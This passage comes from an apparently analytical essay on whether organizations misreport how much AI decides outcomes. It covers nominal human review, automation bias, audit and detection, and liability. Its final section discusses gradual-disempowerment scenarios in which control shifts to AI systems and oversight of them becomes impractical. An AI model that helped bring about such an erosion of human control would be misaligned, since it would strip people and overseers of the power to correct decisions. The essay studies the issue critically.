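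Companies also know that one audience can read what they tell another. Under the AI Act, sales material counts as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A cautious company might respond with language vague enough for everyone, such as "AI-powered and human-led". In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) found that passages about AI in the filings of large US companies became 6.3 times as frequent between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025. Passages describing AI in actual use became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements. This could reflect deliberate vagueness or honest warnings about the risks of AI, which fall into the same category.

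### How to test the hypothesis

Researchers could collect companies' descriptions of a few hundred AI systems from securities filings, marketing and regulatory filings from the same year. They would remove names and letterheads so that scorers couldn't tell who each description was written for, then have the scorers rate how large a role it gave the AI. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should be higher in documents for investors and customers than in those for regulators.

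A gap between the documents would not show which one was wrong. For that, researchers would need logs or a trial that withheld the AI's output. Suppose a supplier tells investors that its tool settles 90% of screening outcomes and tells a regulator that it settles 10%:

| What the records show | What the supplier did |
|---|---|
| 90% | Understated to the regulator |
| 50% | Misled both |
| 10% | Overstated to investors |
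| 90% of first-round rejections but 10% of job offers | Perhaps neither, if each document made clear which it meant |

A company's descriptions of AI's role can also differ for innocent reasons. The marketing department and the lawyers may never have checked their descriptions against each other, or may be describing different versions of the software. A new legal threshold for which uses of AI are covered would help to separate these causes from deliberate misreporting. Carelessness should produce much the same gap before and after Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027. If companies are responding to incentives, they should start describing a smaller role for AI to regulators and applicants around that date, while their investor material and their logged use of the tool stay the same.

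None of Ju, Li or Karasan compares securities filings, marketing and regulatory filings for the same system, and no other known study does.

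## Which incentives grow stronger as AI becomes more capable

The reasons to understate reliance on AI, and the reasons to overstate it, could both change as AI improves. The argument that better AI will favor understatement has five steps:

1. The more accurate an AI system is, the more sense it makes to follow its recommendations.
2. AI will therefore settle a larger share of outcomes.
3. The larger that share, the more an organization loses by admitting it.
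4. The chance of detection will not rise enough to make up for this.
5. The incentive to understate will therefore grow.

In the condition *K* > *pF* + *B*, the cost an organization avoids by understating AI's role (*K*) therefore rises faster than the expected sanction (*pF*).

AI is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Freelance projects are very different from benefit claims, so these scores don't measure how accurately AI makes decisions about people.

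### When it makes sense to defer

Suppose an official at the hypothetical claims agency would decide 85% of claims correctly on her own, the AI gets 90% right, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 22% of claims, and she is right in 39% of those disagreements. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, she is right in 5% of them. Unless she can tell when she is likely to be right, she would make fewer errors by always following the AI.

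She may be able to tell, for instance because an applicant has told her something that isn't in the file. But medical trials suggest that people struggle to use such advantages to make better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials. In the earliest trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the other two, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the case for deferring to AI has probably become stronger since then.

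People also defer when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

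Most of these experiments don't vary the AI's quality, so they can't show whether people defer more as it improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* addressed this with a model and an experiment on recruiters. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and got better at working with it.

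A run of good advice may have a similar effect. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cited, the first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those first ten suggestions, but a highly accurate system would give its users a much longer run of correct ones.

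Some people rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The doctors may have reached their own conclusions, or the chatbot may have told them little they wouldn't have learned anyway. These results are compatible with Dell'Acqua's, but they show that good advice doesn't always determine the outcome.

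### What it costs to review properly

Suppose full review of a claim takes half an hour, officials earn £20 an hour, and they catch half of the AI's errors. Reviewing 10,000 claims then costs £100,000, however accurate the AI is:

| AI's error rate | Errors | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | £200 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | £2,000 |

If each uncaught error costs the agency £1,000, full review saves it £400,000 at the higher error rate and loses it £50,000 at the lower one.

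The agency also avoids legal duties worth £60,000 a year if it can say that an official reviews every claim. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 claims would take an official 83 hours and cost about £1,700. This nominal review catches nothing, but it leaves the agency about £58,000 better off than no review, provided that nobody detects it. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, full review is worth £460,000, so the agency has no reason to fake it. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the legal reward is the same but full review is worth only £10,000, so faking it pays better.

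The assumption that officials still catch half of the errors is probably generous, because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). If the officials caught only 30 of the 100 errors, each one caught would cost £3,333. The paper also warns against judging safety by the error rate alone. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

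An agency that pays an official for half an hour of review can't be sure she spends it reviewing carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models an employer that can't observe effort and pays people according to whether their final answers are correct. Suppose careful review takes effort that the official values at £10 per claim, and she would catch half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, her effort makes the final decision five percentage points more likely to be right, so she needs a bonus of at least £200 per correct decision to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, her effort adds only half a percentage point, so she needs at least £2,000. The agency would owe this on almost every claim, or nearly £20 million in total. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required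 payment grows without limit as errors become rarer, although some rules can slow the rise.

Their solution is to plant errors. The agency could replace the AI's recommendation with a wrong one in a random 2% of claims and pay officials £1,000 for each one they catch. An official who reviews carefully would then have a 1% chance of earning £1,000 on every claim, which covers her £10 of effort. The agency would expect to pay £100,000 in total, regardless of the AI's own error rate. As with any planted test, officials must not be able to recognize the planted errors, and the agency has to correct any they miss.

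Another honest option is to review fewer claims. If the 1,000 claims on which the AI is least certain contain 60 of its 100 errors, officials could review those claims for £10,000 and catch 30 errors, at £333 per error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar suggestion, to automate decisions where the AI is highly confident and redirect people to the harder ones. But the agency would have to admit that nobody reviewed the other 9,000 claims, and it would lose the £60,000. A law that rewards human review of every case can therefore encourage nominal review over a better use of officials' time.

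Officials may also lose the ability to review properly. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models reviewers who learn from working through the AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. Suppose working through one failure adds ten times as much skill as leaving one case to the AI removes. To keep their skills steady, people would have to work through half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Few organizations would pay for that much review. An agency that once reviewed decisions properly could end up with officials who sign them because they no longer know how to question them.

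### Whether AI will settle more outcomes

Organizations don't necessarily use a better AI system in the way its accuracy would justify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These figures are good evidence that people still have a formal role in most such systems. They are weaker evidence of how much organizations rely on the AI, because they don't show how carefully anyone evaluated the output.

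Cost may push organizations the other way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which encourages organizations to use unverified output. Organizations could also avoid the best systems. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work Yin and colleagues extend, found that an organization may rationally delay adoption or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged, according to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

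The change could also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which a small improvement in AI can switch a worker from checking its output to accepting it unchecked. An accurate description of the worker's job might therefore become false within months, after a routine software update, without anyone deciding to mislead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that capability sets the pace of AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that human and organizational change will determine how fast. Regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance all slow this transformation. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable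 answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

We can infer two things about underreporting from their argument, though they claim neither. If organizations change slowly, reliance should grow much more slowly than scores on the Remote Labor Index, which would give regulators time to require logs and trials. But the obstacles they list include many of the reasons to understate AI use. A professional body that forbids a use of AI, or a union that resists it, can slow official adoption while making hidden use more attractive. A hospital could then report little AI use while its doctors privately consulted chatbots about most of their patients. Slow official adoption would be evidence against this section's argument only if actual reliance were growing slowly too.

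### Which admissions become more expensive

The motive to avoid regulation is the most likely to strengthen. As AI influences more decisions, more organizations will cross the thresholds for legal duties that they could avoid by understating AI's role. The incentive is strongest where the law depends on human involvement, as in California, because human review becomes less valuable as AI improves, but claiming to do it still brings a legal benefit.

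The incentive to understate AI's role is strongest when an organization's reliance on AI is just above a legal threshold, so it doesn't keep growing with reliance. It could also weaken if better AI makes compliance cheaper by drafting the required documents, or if lawmakers remove the thresholds.

Employers will also have more to hide from their workers if AI can take over whole jobs. But this motive may eventually weaken, because a strike is a threat only while the employer needs the strikers. A company that could run without them might announce its plans openly, especially if investors would approve. This incentive to understate AI's role should therefore be strongest when AI does much of the work but the company still needs its staff.

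As AI improves, liability could push organizations to overstate its role rather than understate it. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once machines are demonstrably better at a type of diagnosis, US malpractice law will require doctors and hospitals to use them. A doctor who overrode the machine would then be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Mock jurors already seem to judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling an AI that was right. A hospital facing this risk would want to show that its doctors followed the AI closely, and might exaggerate how closely.

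Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, replies that better statistics alone don't create such a duty in English law. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular specialist, and it may do worse for patients with rare conditions. Berz would expect doctors to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a clinical guidance body such as England's NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to explain why. In the United States, a lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025) said "I don't think we're there yet", though she expected AI to change what the law requires.

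Even if a duty to use AI arises, organizations may still have an incentive to understate its role. Froomkin and colleagues worry that a machine-only system could repeat its own mistakes, because doctors would no longer produce the data that might correct them. They propose that the standard of care require meaningful human participation as well as the machine, and accept that paying for both would be expensive. A hospital could save that money by having doctors approve diagnoses without studying them. It would then have reason to disclose its use of AI but exaggerate what its doctors did.

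The reversal is also likely to be limited to certain fields. A biopsy can show whether an AI was right about a tumor, so a court can compare the AI's record with a doctor's. Hiring has no comparable test of whether an employer interviewed the right ten of 500 applicants. A rejected applicant would struggle to argue that an employer was negligent for not using AI, while an employer that did use it would still have reason to fear a class action.

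The trust motive is the hardest to forecast. The experiments on disclosure mostly measured the penalty at one moment, so they don't show a trend, and their results are mixed on whether frequent AI users are more forgiving of others who use it. The stakes of a decision may matter more than familiarity with AI. People could stop caring whether AI wrote an email and still object when it dismisses an employee or refuses a benefit, and more capable AI will take on more decisions of that kind. Researchers could track the penalty by repeating an identically worded experiment every year and reporting results separately for routine and serious decisions.

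### Whether detection can keep pace

Override logs become less informative as AI improves. Suppose an official reviews carefully, catches half of the AI's errors and makes no mistaken overrides. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she overrides 5% of its recommendations, so an inspector who checks 100 claims will almost certainly find at least one override. At a 1% error rate she overrides 0.5%, and the inspector has a 61% chance of finding none. If he finds none, he can't distinguish her record from that of a colleague who approves everything. To have a 95% chance of seeing an override, he would need to check about 600 claims, compared with 59 at the 10% error rate.

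Showing that an official deferred too much in a particular case can also be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that proving automation bias requires some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for helping human overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where time pressure and workload can contribute to it.

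Language models could make it harder to spot when an official has reviewed a decision in name only. In the Canadian work permit case, the officer's specific criticisms of the business plan supported the finding that a person had engaged with the application. A language model could write equally specific notes for every file in seconds, and an official could sign them without reading them. Persuasive reasons can also mislead officials. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented to them, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

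AI could also help investigators. An auditor with a few staff might once have read 100 files out of 10,000, but AI could compare every draft with the final decision, flag batches that officials approved within seconds, and check a company's brochures against its regulatory filings. It would also make mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI systems that check other AI systems' work on compliance tasks, and found that elaborate explanations led some of them to reject correct work. An AI auditor with that weakness would wrongly flag honest agencies, so people would still have to investigate each flag.

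An auditor can search only the records that exist. If organizations have to log each recommendation, the time an official spent on it and the final decision, AI should make inspection much cheaper, and the chance of detection might well rise as fast as the incentive to understate. If they don't have to, AI will mostly help the organization, which can use it to produce plausible reasons for decisions no person made. English courts may discourage gaps in the record. Berz describes a case in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In another case, a court refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

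### If institutions need people less

The argument so far assumes that workers, voters and courts can still penalize an organization for what it admits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether they will keep that power. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need employees who earn enough to be customers. If AI can do the work instead, governments and companies have one less reason to treat people well, and people have fewer ways to object.

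Competition can shift control to AI without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more control to AI, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. Politicians might still formally make decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing law. Oversight boards might survive, but the systems could become so complex that reviewing them would require more AI. For comparison, Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

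*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also assume that institutions won't respond in time, for example by legally protecting human roles. Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful about existing institutions, which they regard as a source of stability but in need of serious reform.

Kulveit and colleagues write about power rather than disclosure, so applying their argument to underreporting is again an inference. In the early stages, competition would push organizations to cut real oversight while laws and public opinion still demanded it. Organizations would then have strong reasons to keep human signatories and describe them as the real decision-makers. Official records would show people in charge long after AI had begun to decide most outcomes, and the public would have less warning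 that it was losing influence.

The incentive to understate AI's role could later weaken if organizations depended less on the public. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes, work or consent would lose little by admitting that AI made its decisions. More candid disclosure would then be a sign that the public could no longer do much about it. To tell this apart from real progress, researchers would need to check whether people can still change how an organization decides, by appealing, striking, suing or voting, after it admits relying heavily on AI.
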